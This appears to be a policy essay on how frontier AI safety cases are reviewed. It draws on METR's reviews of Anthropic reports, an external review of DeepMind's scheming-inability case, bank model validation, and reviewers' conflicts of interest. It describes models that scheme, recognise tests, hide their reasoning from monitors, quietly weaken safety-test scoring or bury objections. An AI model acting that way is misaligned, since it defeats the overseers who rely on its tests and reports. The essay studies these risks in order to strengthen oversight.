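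Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic asked them what they had meant, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result, because an employee may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It also thought the survey's wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. The title included the safety level the survey was meant to rule in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

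In the original version of its review, METR (2026) also objected that one of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up, and that Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic explained that this person had clearly been answering a different question. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR dropped the objection from its updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

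METR rated the small sample as only a minor issue, which seems lenient. Even if Anthropic had picked fifteen research staff at random and all of them had answered no, as many as 18% of the staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. But a larger sample would not have helped if staff are poor judges of the matter. METR doubted that they were well calibrated, because it had learned from its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

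Other objections concerned the structure of the argument. Anthropic did not explain why AI research would be automated before, say, dangerous biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument with evidence. It did not investigate far because it lacks expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also considered only full automation, but research could accelerate enormously if AI models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

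METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it judged the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this" and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field. Public use is better evidence about automated research than about catastrophes, because many users have good reasons to get an AI model to do research for them and would probably talk about it if they succeeded. But Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model.

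The split verdict also affects how to read METR's grades. METR rated several issues "significant" but none "critical", a grade it reserved for issues that would make it disagree with the conclusion. Without the outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have graded some of these issues as critical. A reader who saw only the grades could easily think the argument was stronger than METR found it.

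### Four person-months on a DeepMind safety case

Scheming is when an AI model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm in this way. DeepMind argued that to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind therefore needed to show only that Gemini lacked one of these, not that its aims were good. As evidence, it offered five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

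Six people carried out the review, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Their experience covered safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, but some had never worked on a safety case. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers break a case into claims, arguments and evidence, then look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a step. Each person read the case alone and wrote down initial doubts before the group discussed it. Later, two members each took one branch of the argument and criticised the other's findings. The team also worked out its own account of how severe harm might happen, and wrote three counter-cases against the parts the argument depended on most.

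DeepMind's claim that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth depended on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody had to hide anything in either case, because the ordinary controls failed to stop the change.

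These counterexamples are imperfect. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate harm, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers adopted as a threshold for severe harm. But in CrowdStrike's case, one approved change did enormous damage. A model trying to cause such damage might need the right access more than stealth.

The eleven awareness tests turned out to be weaker evidence than eleven independent tests would have been. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues treated the eleven as roughly three distinct tests. Suppose a model with situational awareness would fail any one test 30% of the time for an unrelated reason, such as clumsiness with tools. Its chance of failing eleven independent tests would be about 1 in 560,000,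 but its chance of failing three would be about 1 in 37.

The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim. They judged that the evidence as a whole moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities DeepMind had tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in actual use. Two reviewers tried to weigh the evidence more formally by estimating how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They found the added rigor useful but thought the probabilities were too subjective to publish.

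DeepMind had also tested mainly the language model itself. The reviewers treat the model as one of eleven components of a deployed system; others include memory, tools, monitors and human overseers. Some of these other components can make up for what the model lacks. For instance, if a model could not infer where it was running, its instructions might state it.

The reviewers had little access to DeepMind. The company clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to release Gemini or was only research. They judged the safety case by the standard for a release decision, which is harsh if DeepMind never meant it to support one. They praised DeepMind for publishing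 an unusually explicit argument and thought its gaps were typical of the field.

### Which flaws needed frontier expertise

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports are a useful comparison because they dealt more with how AI models work internally. For the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic at first reported that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

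METR also argued that Claude Opus 4 might recognise a test, or act on a bad motive, without reasoning about it in words, so monitors that read its reasoning would miss it. Anthropic had cited experiments in which auditors uncovered a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. METR thought these experiments were weak evidence that auditors would catch subtler problems, because the trained behaviour was so broad and easy to trigger that they were bound to find it.

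In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. As in the review of automated research, METR was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

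The table sorts the main flaws from all these reviews by the knowledge that a person would plausibly need to notice them.

| Flaw | Found by | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The survey's lowest answer covered any chance below 50% | METR, automated research | Survey design |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | METR, automated research | Careful counting, with access to the answers |
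| DeepMind's main claim covered all severe harm, but its argument covered only scheming | Barrett and colleagues | Logic |
| Nine of eleven awareness tests were alike | Barrett and colleagues | Basic statistics and a close reading of the tests |
| One change approved under ordinary oversight can do severe harm | Barrett and colleagues | Knowledge of past accidents |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research is an early proxy for other fields | METR, automated research | Logic to notice, expertise in those fields to resolve |
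| Partly automated research could still accelerate greatly | METR, automated research | Some knowledge of how AI research works |
| Instructions and tools can supply what a model lacks | Barrett and colleagues | Knowledge of how developers build AI agents |
| Training may have taught a model to hide its reasoning | METR, sabotage in 2025 | Frontier expertise and private information |
| A model might recognise a test without reasoning in words | METR, sabotage in 2025 | Frontier expertise |

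A careful reviewer without frontier expertise could have seen that Anthropic's survey could not support a claim of very low risk and that DeepMind's tests were less varied than they looked. A lack of expertise can't explain why the survey's faults reached the published report, since Anthropic has plenty of frontier experts and had carried out an internal review. That review is not public, so the reviewers may have raised these faults without effect. JPMorgan's validators likewise had the skill to catch the spreadsheet error but did not check for it.

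Some of the useful knowledge came from outside AI. Barrett and colleagues drew on safety engineering, where a system that could cause severe harm typically needs a failure probability of around one in a billion, and nobody expects to demonstrate this by testing the system's outward behaviour. Reviewers with the same training as the builders might not have thought to ask for a list of hazards or a description of the whole deployed system. Matching the builders' skills is therefore not enough, because part of the job requires skills that the builders lack.

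Frontier expertise mattered much more for deciding whether a conclusion was true despite a weak argument than for finding the argument's faults. A survey specialist could have found most of the faults in Anthropic's questionnaire, but could have concluded only that it didn't establish its conclusion. METR could go further because it had done its own testing of Opus 4.6. Reviewers without frontier skills can often show that an argument is inadequate, which is reason enough to send it back when the developer has to justify a release. They would need frontier skills to approve a release responsibly.

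One weakness of the sorting is that a flaw looks easier to find once someone has pointed it out. Barrett and colleagues noticed that the team members who found the most problems on a first reading had more experience with AI, AI tests and safety engineering. This suggests that experience helps even with flaws that seem purely logical in hindsight. A developer could test this by giving statisticians and AI researchers the same safety argument, with planted flaws, and comparing what each group finds.

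The table also omits any flaws that nobody found. METR did not investigate whether biology or cybersecurity might be automated before AI research, and a mistake that only a specialist in those fields would recognise could remain in Anthropic's argument. Counting the rows would therefore understate the need for specialist knowledge. The premise is right that some essential parts of a review need rare skills, but it goes too far, because people without those skills can also criticise a safety argument effectively.

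### Is checking easier than building?

One objection is that the skills gap may not matter much, because checking an argument is easier than constructing one. The developer's argument depends on every step, so a reviewer needs to find only one that fails. The DeepMind review supports this objection, since six people working part-time, some of them new to safety cases, raised serious doubts about both branches of the argument.

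The advantage shrinks when the developer leaves out material the reviewer needs. Barrett and colleagues spent much of their time on work they would have expected DeepMind to supply, including a definition of severe harm, a description of the deployed system and an analysis of how harm could arise, so they had to build part of the safety case before they could check it. They write that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. METR's question about training pressure came from its own checklist, and a reviewer who only followed the steps in Anthropic's draft might never have asked it.

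Claims that a model can't do something are also unusually hard to check, because the model's failure on tests doesn't prove them. To confirm such a claim, the reviewer has to consider every way the model might succeed, including ways its builders haven't thought of, and this may take as much skill as building the model did. Safety arguments rely heavily on such claims. A reviewer can often show with little effort that one of them lacks support, but confirming one takes much more. METR needed its own tests and months of public use to do it.

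Even if checking is easier than building, it may also be too slow to affect the decision. METR's official review of the automated research section took more than seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April 2026. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. The DeepMind review took three months for one round of criticism. The reviewers do not know whether a faster cycle is possible, or how many rounds a proper exchange with a developer would need.

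### AI systems as reviewers

AI models could supply some of the missing skill and speed. Developers already use them for a related task. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it plans them. Checking a model's actions is different from checking an argument that the model is safe, but both involve searching a lot of material for problems.

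The evidence on how well AI models would review safety arguments is mostly indirect. Anthropic's Model 2 diagnosed the company's past research problems well enough to show that it can follow frontier technical work and find mistakes in it, but one stage of Anthropic's automated monitoring did badly in two tests. METR had the same doubts about AI and human auditors when it came to subtle misbehaviour. None of this measures how often an AI reviewer would find a false premise in a written safety argument or object to a sound one.

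AI models seem most promising for finding the ordinary flaws in the table. A model could compare a survey summary with the individual answers, or check whether a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. It could do this in minutes for every draft, which would help developers that can't wait three months for a review. Human reviewers would then have more time for questions that need frontier expertise.

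The AI model with the most relevant skill and access for the review will often be the developer's own. Suppose Anthropic asks Claude to review the argument that Claude will not commit sabotage. Claude's approval is evidence only if Claude is trustworthy, which is what the argument is meant to show. Using a different Claude model would help only a little if similar training gave both models the same bad habits. The developer also writes the reviewer's instructions and can run the review again if it dislikes the answer.

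Barrett and colleagues describe how a similar circularity could weaken the evidence. Google DeepMind uses Gemini models to write and review code, including code for the systems that test and monitor AI models. A misaligned model could slightly loosen the scoring of a safety test, and the people checking the code might approve the change because they trust code from AI. Months later, a more capable model could pass the weakened test. The reviewers rated the plausibility of this pathway as low to moderate, but rising. They thought it highly plausible that, without strong oversight, staff would gradually hand over so much work to AI that they no longer understood their own safety systems. This could happen even if the model were not misaligned.

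These problems affect approvals much more than objections. If Claude points out that one of the sixteen employees never answered the crucial question, a person can check the survey, whether or not Claude is trustworthy. But if Claude reports that it found nothing wrong, nobody can verify this without repeating the review. A developer can therefore use its own models to raise additional objections, as long as it never treats a lack of objections from them as evidence of safety. Even then, a model trying to get an argument approved could hide a serious objection among hundreds of trivial ones.

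Another company's model would have less in common with the model under review, but the developer would have to share confidential details with a competitor's system. The reviewer might also still miss some of the same problems, since the leading companies train their models in similar ways. Planting flaws could help measure how many an AI reviewer catches, although a model that recognises the test may work harder on it than on a real review.

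OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. If a model is skilled enough to judge a frontier safety argument, people may therefore be less able to see how it reached its judgement. A developer that relied on such a model as a reviewer would still need people with enough frontier expertise to check the model's work.

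## Small safety teams and reviewers who believe in the mission

Most people who know enough to review a frontier safety argument work for an AI developer, often the one that wrote the argument. They may have built the safeguards it describes or own shares in the company, and many took the job because they think the company's work matters to the world. The third premise of the argument from four conditions is that bank validators have no such interest in the outcome. This premise follows the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), under which validators generally have no "stake in whether a model is determined to be valid".

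A reviewer can have a stake in the verdict through authorship, money or belief. Someone who helped build a safeguard would rather not find that it fails. Someone who owns shares in the developer loses money if a delay lowers the share price. Someone who thinks a release will make the world safer, or more dangerous, cares about the verdict even with nothing to gain personally.

Bank supervisors addressed whether reviewers had built the model and how they were paid, but said almost nothing about reviewers' beliefs, presumably because few people have strong convictions about a mortgage model. In their 2026 revision, which puts rigour ahead of structure, the Federal Reserve and OCC dropped the sentence about reviewers having a stake in the outcome. Their example of a conflict of interest is now mismatched incentives between a bank's development and validation groups.

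### How many people could do the reviewing

AI developers do not publish how many people review their safety arguments. The best recent figure covers safety work of every kind and comes from a March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), which calls it a rough estimate. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, about 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

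These numbers depend heavily on who counts as safety staff, and Mentat points out that the term is undefined. A narrower definition gives a much smaller figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) and that only about 16 remained by August. Neither figure is a count of reviewers, because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests does safety work but may never have criticised a safety argument.

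Better staffing data is available for banks. RMA (2024), an association for bank risk managers, surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks. Respondents at banks with more than $250 billion in assets reported an average of 115 internal validation staff and wanted 18 more. An earlier survey by RMA (2023) found a median of two model developers for every validator. In a later survey by ProSight (2026), RMA's successor, banks of all sizes still reported too few validators. The trade-press article *From gatekeeper to coach* describes cuts to model risk teams.

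A bank with 50,000 employees and 115 validators would have 0.2% of its workforce in validation, far below Olson's 3.4%, so the staffing figures don't show that AI developers care less about safety than banks do about models. The important difference is that validators review other people's models, while much of a developer's safety staff builds things that someone else should review. If 20 of OpenAI's 200 safety employees reviewed the work of the other 180, each reviewer would have nine colleagues to keep up with, compared with two for the median bank validator, even before counting the researchers who train the models.

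### When the authors are also the reviewers

A small team can easily lack a qualified reviewer who had no part in the work. Suppose only six employees understand how a developer monitors its AI agents. Four designed the monitors, and the other two wrote the part of the safety argument that relies on them. Any competent internal reviewer would then be reviewing something they helped make. A bank can avoid this more often because many analysts understand credit models, including some who have never worked on the one under review.

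Public reports suggest that a few people hold several of these roles. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report on his resignation. In 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the company had put all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by someone who had worked there for five years. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy and can propose changes to it, which the board has to approve.

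This overlap makes sense because the people who understand a risk best should help write the rules about it. But it also means that an assumption made at the design stage can go through drafting and review without anyone doubting it. Outside reviewers found that nine of Google DeepMind's eleven awareness tests were alike, and it helped that they had not started out thinking of them as eleven separate tests. Small teams also make criticism personal. If two colleagues take turns reviewing each other's sections, each has a reason to go easy on the other.

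One remedy is to choose reviewers for each claim instead of for the whole document. The 2011 guidance, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also adopted, similarly allowed developers to do some validation work under independent review. The table shows how choosing reviewers by claim might work for an imaginary team of five.

| Claim | Built the safeguard or test | Drafted the argument | No part in either |
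|---|---|---|---|
| Filters block help with biological weapons | Ana, Ben | Ana | Chen, Dara, Eli |
| Monitors would catch sabotage | Chen, Dara | Dara | Ana, Ben, Eli |
| The model cannot automate research | Ben, Eli | Eli | Ana, Chen, Dara |
| Together, the safeguards keep the risk acceptable | All five | Ana, Dara | Nobody |

Each claim has three possible reviewers, though they may need time to learn an unfamiliar subject. Nobody on the team can independently review the overall conclusion, which decides the release. Reviewing claims one at a time could also miss flaws in how they fit together. For example, the team that builds the monitors may assume that the filters cover a group of users, while the filter team assumes that the monitors do.

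The company could choose someone outside the safety team to review the conclusion. Anthropic has committed to sharing its final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Many of them will have had no part in the safeguards. But receiving a report doesn't oblige anyone to criticise it, and an engineer with her own deadline may read only the summary. A developer could assign two or three of these readers to review the overall conclusion, and excuse them from other work until they finish. They would be new to some of the subject, but their distance from the people who wrote the report would still be useful.

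### Borrowing reviewers from a competitor

Another developer's safety staff have the right skills and did not write the argument. OpenAI could send someone to review Anthropic's next Risk Report, and Anthropic could do the same for OpenAI. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that by mid-September 2026 OpenAI had been working on safety with the other two largest Western developers, Google and Anthropic, for several weeks. The three also plan a joint safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Such a body could employ shared reviewers, although the companies have not announced that it will.

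Confidentiality is the main obstacle. A useful review requires details of how a company trains and monitors its models, which are what a competitor would most like to know. Companies already try to stop departing staff from taking this knowledge to rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was enforcing clauses that kept some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months. A reviewer on loan from a competitor would take the same knowledge back without changing jobs.

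The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni show how badly this can go when there is no agreed route for sharing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but did not say what they had shared. 爱范儿 reports that Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, said safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information was crucial to judging whether the dismissals were justified. Without knowing what was shared, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a serious leak or a sensible request for a second opinion.

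The companies could reduce the problem by having reviewers read the documents on the developer's premises and take away only their findings. They could also bar reviewers from related work at their own company for a few months. Borrowed reviewers would still have a stake in the outcome, because a delay at one company helps its rivals. Two companies that review each other regularly might instead become lenient with each other. A standing group of reviewers who no longer work for any developer would avoid both problems, but they would constantly need to update their skills.

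### Salaries, bonuses and shares

Banks try to keep validators' pay from depending on their verdicts. The US bank agencies' *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies* (2010) advised banks to base incentive pay for risk-control staff mainly on the objectives of their own jobs, because tying it to the results of the business they check would create a conflict of interest. The 2011 guidance suggested tying pay to the quality of the review.

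A validator may still own shares in the bank, but one model seldom changes their value much. Suppose a validator has $50,000 of shares in a bank worth $200 billion, and a new model would add $100 million to the bank's value. Approving the model would make the validator $25 richer, and a reputation for being difficult could easily cost more than that.

An AI developer's fortunes depend on a handful of models, and shares can be a large part of an employee's wealth. Developers do not publish what their safety staff own, but one case gives an idea of the scale. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and estimated that the shares at risk made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares,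 and it dropped the condition. In October 2025, according to Reuters, current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of OpenAI shares at a $500 billion valuation.

Suppose a safety reviewer owns $5 million of shares, and a long delay to the next model would lower their value by 2%. A successful objection would cost the reviewer $100,000. The shares also give the reviewer a reason to fear a catastrophe, but a weak one. If the release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that made the shares worthless, the expected loss on them would be $5,000. The reviewer would have a financial reason to favour release until the chance of catastrophe reached 2%, because the most the reviewer can lose on the shares is $5 million, however much harm everyone else suffers.

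A reviewer who has already taken enough money out of the company never to work again has less to fear from annoying the chief executive. After Robinson resigned, some commentators online argued that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold, and joked that people find their moral compass once their descendants no longer need to work (爱范儿 collected the remarks). Disclosure is a reasonable request. But if, as the joke implies, people speak more freely when their income no longer depends on the company, that is also a reason to let reviewers sell early.

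Anthropic has fairly strict conflict-of-interest rules for external reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation's reporting line may not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic. The company wants reviewers with reasons to be candid, so it would avoid a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. It consults the board on the choice of reviewers and needs the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

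These rules do not apply to the employees who give internal feedback on the same report. Employees could hardly meet them, since a salary is a financial interest. Anthropic promises not to impose agreements that would stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns, and to protect staff who report breaches of the policy from retaliation. These promises make objecting less risky, but reviewers still gain from a successful release.

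A developer could go further by paying reviewers in cash or in a broad investment fund while they hold the role, or by letting them sell their existing shares at a price fixed before the review begins. Some good candidates would turn the job down because they would miss gains their colleagues might make if the company's shares multiplied in value. The company could make up part of the difference with higher salaries. If that proved too expensive, it would still have an estimate of how much money the conflict of interest involves.

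### Reviewers who care about the verdict

A mission-motivated reviewer cares how the verdict affects the world, apart from any effect on pay or career. Many safety employees chose the field for this reason. The trait is an advantage in one respect, because a person who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe has a strong reason to keep looking for problems after an indifferent colleague would have stopped.

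Belief in the mission can also lead a reviewer to approve a weak argument. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused to make its models safer while others carried on with weak protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the careless companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do its research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, and that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its policy does not cover. But a reviewer who accepts this reasoning has a moral motive to keep the company ahead of its competitors.

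Suppose such a reviewer believes that releasing a model would add 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a catastrophe, and that delaying it would add 2 in 1,000 by letting a less careful rival take the lead. The reviewer approves the release, but a colleague who thinks a delay would add no risk objects. They agree about the model and its safeguards but disagree about competition between companies, which neither may know much about. Someone who saw only their verdicts would think they had read the safety evidence differently.

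A developer can deal with part of this by asking reviewers a narrower question. A bank validator judges whether a model works, while others decide whether the bank needs it to keep up with competitors. A safety reviewer could judge only whether the evidence supports the stated level of risk. Arguments about competitors would go in a separate document, reviewed by different people with knowledge of those competitors. People cannot switch off their beliefs, and everyone in the company will know what depends on the answer. But a reviewer who has to write down a figure for the risk will find it harder to lower that figure unnoticed because of a view about competitors.

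### What economists expect of motivated staff

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models employees who care about their work for its own sake and whose effort the employer cannot observe. The employee chooses an effort *e*, which is also the probability that a project succeeds, at a personal cost of *e*²/2. Success is worth π to the employer. It gives the employee a bonus *b* and a private satisfaction θ, which is larger when the two agree about the mission.

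The employee's best effort is *e* = *b* + θ. If the employee has no attractive alternative job and π is larger than θ, the employer's best bonus is (π − θ)/2. For π = 0.6 and an employee who doesn't care about the mission (θ = 0), the bonus and the effort are both 0.3. If θ rises to 0.4, the bonus falls to 0.1 and the effort rises to 0.5. The employer gets more work for less money, which helps to explain why organisations with a mission look for people who share it.

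The model assumes that both sides want the same success, which is in doubt in a safety review. A high θ means a thorough review if the reviewer's satisfaction comes from finding flaws, but if it comes from keeping the company ahead, a high θ means more effort in the wrong direction, and a small bonus for good criticism will not outweigh that. Besley and Ghatak also find that hiring people who share the mission can make an organisation resist change. People who joined a company to build safe AI by staying at the frontier may find it hard to consider that staying there is a mistake.

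Prendergast's *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007) is about officials, such as police officers and social workers, who must investigate a case before deciding how to treat someone. Their employer cannot easily pay them for careful investigation, so how well they investigate depends on how much they care. Prendergast concludes that the employer should choose biased people, because an official who shared the employer's balanced view would not care enough to investigate carefully. In some jobs the best official favours the client more than the employer does, and in others is more hostile to the client.

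Product teams nearly always want approval, whether or not it is warranted, so they are more like suspects than patients. By this logic, a developer should choose reviewers who are more worried than the company is. But Prendergast also finds that such jobs tend to attract both the people the employer most wants and those it least wants, because both care about influencing the outcome. A safety team that recruits by conviction could therefore hire some people who want to stop dangerous releases and others who want to make sure the right company wins.

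Bias also changes how informative a reviewer's verdict is. Suppose a very worried reviewer objects to 90% of flawed safety arguments and 60% of sound ones, while a calmer one objects to 70% and 10%. The worried reviewer's objection multiplies the odds that an argument is flawed by only 1.5 (90 ÷ 60), while the calmer reviewer's multiplies them by 7 (70 ÷ 10). Executives who notice this will start to ignore the worried reviewer. But the worried reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by 4 (40 ÷ 10), compared with 3 for the calmer reviewer's (90 ÷ 30). A developer could roughly estimate these rates by running tests with planted flaws.

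*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) models a decision-maker who can choose one of two options or a default between them. Evidence may exist for either option, and finding it takes effort. The decision-maker can reward investigators only according to the decision, not according to how hard they looked. If a single investigator is rewarded whenever the decision departs from the default, they have no reason to keep looking after finding evidence for one option, because evidence for the other would restore the default and cancel the reward. If the investigator is instead rewarded when the default stands, they can earn the reward by doing nothing. Assigning a separate advocate to each option gives both a reason to look for evidence.

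Neither advocate in this model is impartial, but the decision is still well informed. A safety reviewer with a stake in the verdict could therefore be a good one, provided that stake is the opposite of the drafter's and a third person decides. OpenAI's dissent report, in which one employee has to argue against a training team's safety documentation, partly follows this structure. But the employee needs a reason to win the argument, and someone who writes the report for a week and then returns to the team that wanted the run doesn't have one.

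### What the resignations show

The most visible way mission-motivated staff respond to disagreement with their employer is to resign. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, left after what he described as a long disagreement with its leadership over priorities. He complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Kokotajlo told Fortune that the other departures that year were people "individually giving up".

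Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for powerful AI, left in October 2024. Obsolete's *End of an Era* infers that the company had been too strict about what he could publish, and that he felt its executives were not listening. Brundage himself also gave independence as a reason. He thought that it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there every day, and that people were right to be suspicious of policy ideas from an industry with money at stake.

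In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", as Tech Brew (2026) reported. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. These two cases are less relevant to safety reviews, because Sharma's letter covered several crises besides AI and Hitzig's objection concerned users' privacy and trust more than catastrophic risk.

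Robinson's resignation that October is more relevant because he had overseen the safety reports. He argued in The Atlantic that the problem was OpenAI's culture of sprinting from launch to launch, and that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing as AI systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures. A few days earlier it had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company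 defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust".

These cases are good evidence that belief can outweigh money and career for some people, but weaker evidence that the companies' safety arguments were wrong. Most of the departing staff criticised priorities or culture without naming a release that should have been stopped. People who leave also have their own reasons to present leaving as a matter of principle, and the companies' brief replies rarely answer the specific complaint.

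Belief in the mission could also make reviewers more lenient, but this effect is much harder to observe, because someone who approved a doubtful safety argument to keep their company ahead is unlikely to say so publicly. Leike's next step is suggestive, though. He joined Anthropic, a competitor that also trains frontier models. A person can evidently think one developer careless and still believe that a more careful one should build the same technology.

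Departures may also change the mix of views on a team. Suppose a team starts with ten reviewers inclined to see danger and ten inclined to trust the company. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second leave each year, and nobody replaces them, about three worried reviewers and seven trusting ones remain after three years. The worried share has fallen from half to about a third, although nobody has changed their mind and the company has not pushed anyone out. A developer that wants worried reviewers can prevent this by hiring people who share the doubts of those who left.

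Some dissatisfied staff stay. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt inside their own companies. Researchers whom a company badly needs can press for changes that a validator in a large bank could not, because a rival would quickly hire them. But their influence depends on being hard to replace, and a reviewer whose main skill is criticism may not have that influence.

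### Whether belief can improve on the bank arrangement

Taking away a validator's reasons to approve a model does not give the validator a reason to reject it. A validator who presses an unwelcome finding can expect an argument with the business and perhaps a delay that others resent. If the validator drops the finding, there will probably be no consequences for years. JPMorgan's reviewers did not trade the portfolio that the faulty model covered, but they still approved the model with a list of things to fix.

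Industry surveys suggest that findings seldom lead to the strongest response. In the ProSight survey, 40% of respondents said their institution would stop using a model after a severe enough finding until someone fixed the problem. Only 2% thought that vendors explained the hidden workings of their models very well, yet 96% had not ended a vendor relationship over model-risk failings in three years. Banks may have found cheaper solutions than replacing a vendor, which can be expensive, but these answers still make it seem unlikely that validators press every point until they win.

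Mission-motivated reviewers plausibly do better here. They have a reason to keep reading after the deadline and to repeat an objection that executives disliked the first time. The comparison with banks is therefore less one-sided than the third premise implies. Bank validators usually have weaker reasons to approve than safety reviewers do, but safety reviewers sometimes have stronger reasons to object. Nobody has tested which arrangement finds more flaws, and the answer probably depends on what the reviewers believe.

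Staff with strong beliefs are most useful when a developer gives them a definite role. The company could appoint someone who doubts the safety argument to attack it, with enough time and access, while the drafters defend it. It could reward the dissenter only for objections that a later reader upholds, since rewarding every objection would encourage many trivial ones. The dissenter should also keep the role for several releases, so that losing one argument is not a reason to resign.

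This arrangement makes the reviewer's stake fairly harmless, but it requires whoever decides between the two sides to be impartial. In *Advocates*, that person wants only the right decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and at OpenAI, a group of senior leaders does. Their work, wealth and quite possibly their beliefs are tied more closely to the company's success than those of the reviewers they would be judging.

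## Who checks that challenge took place

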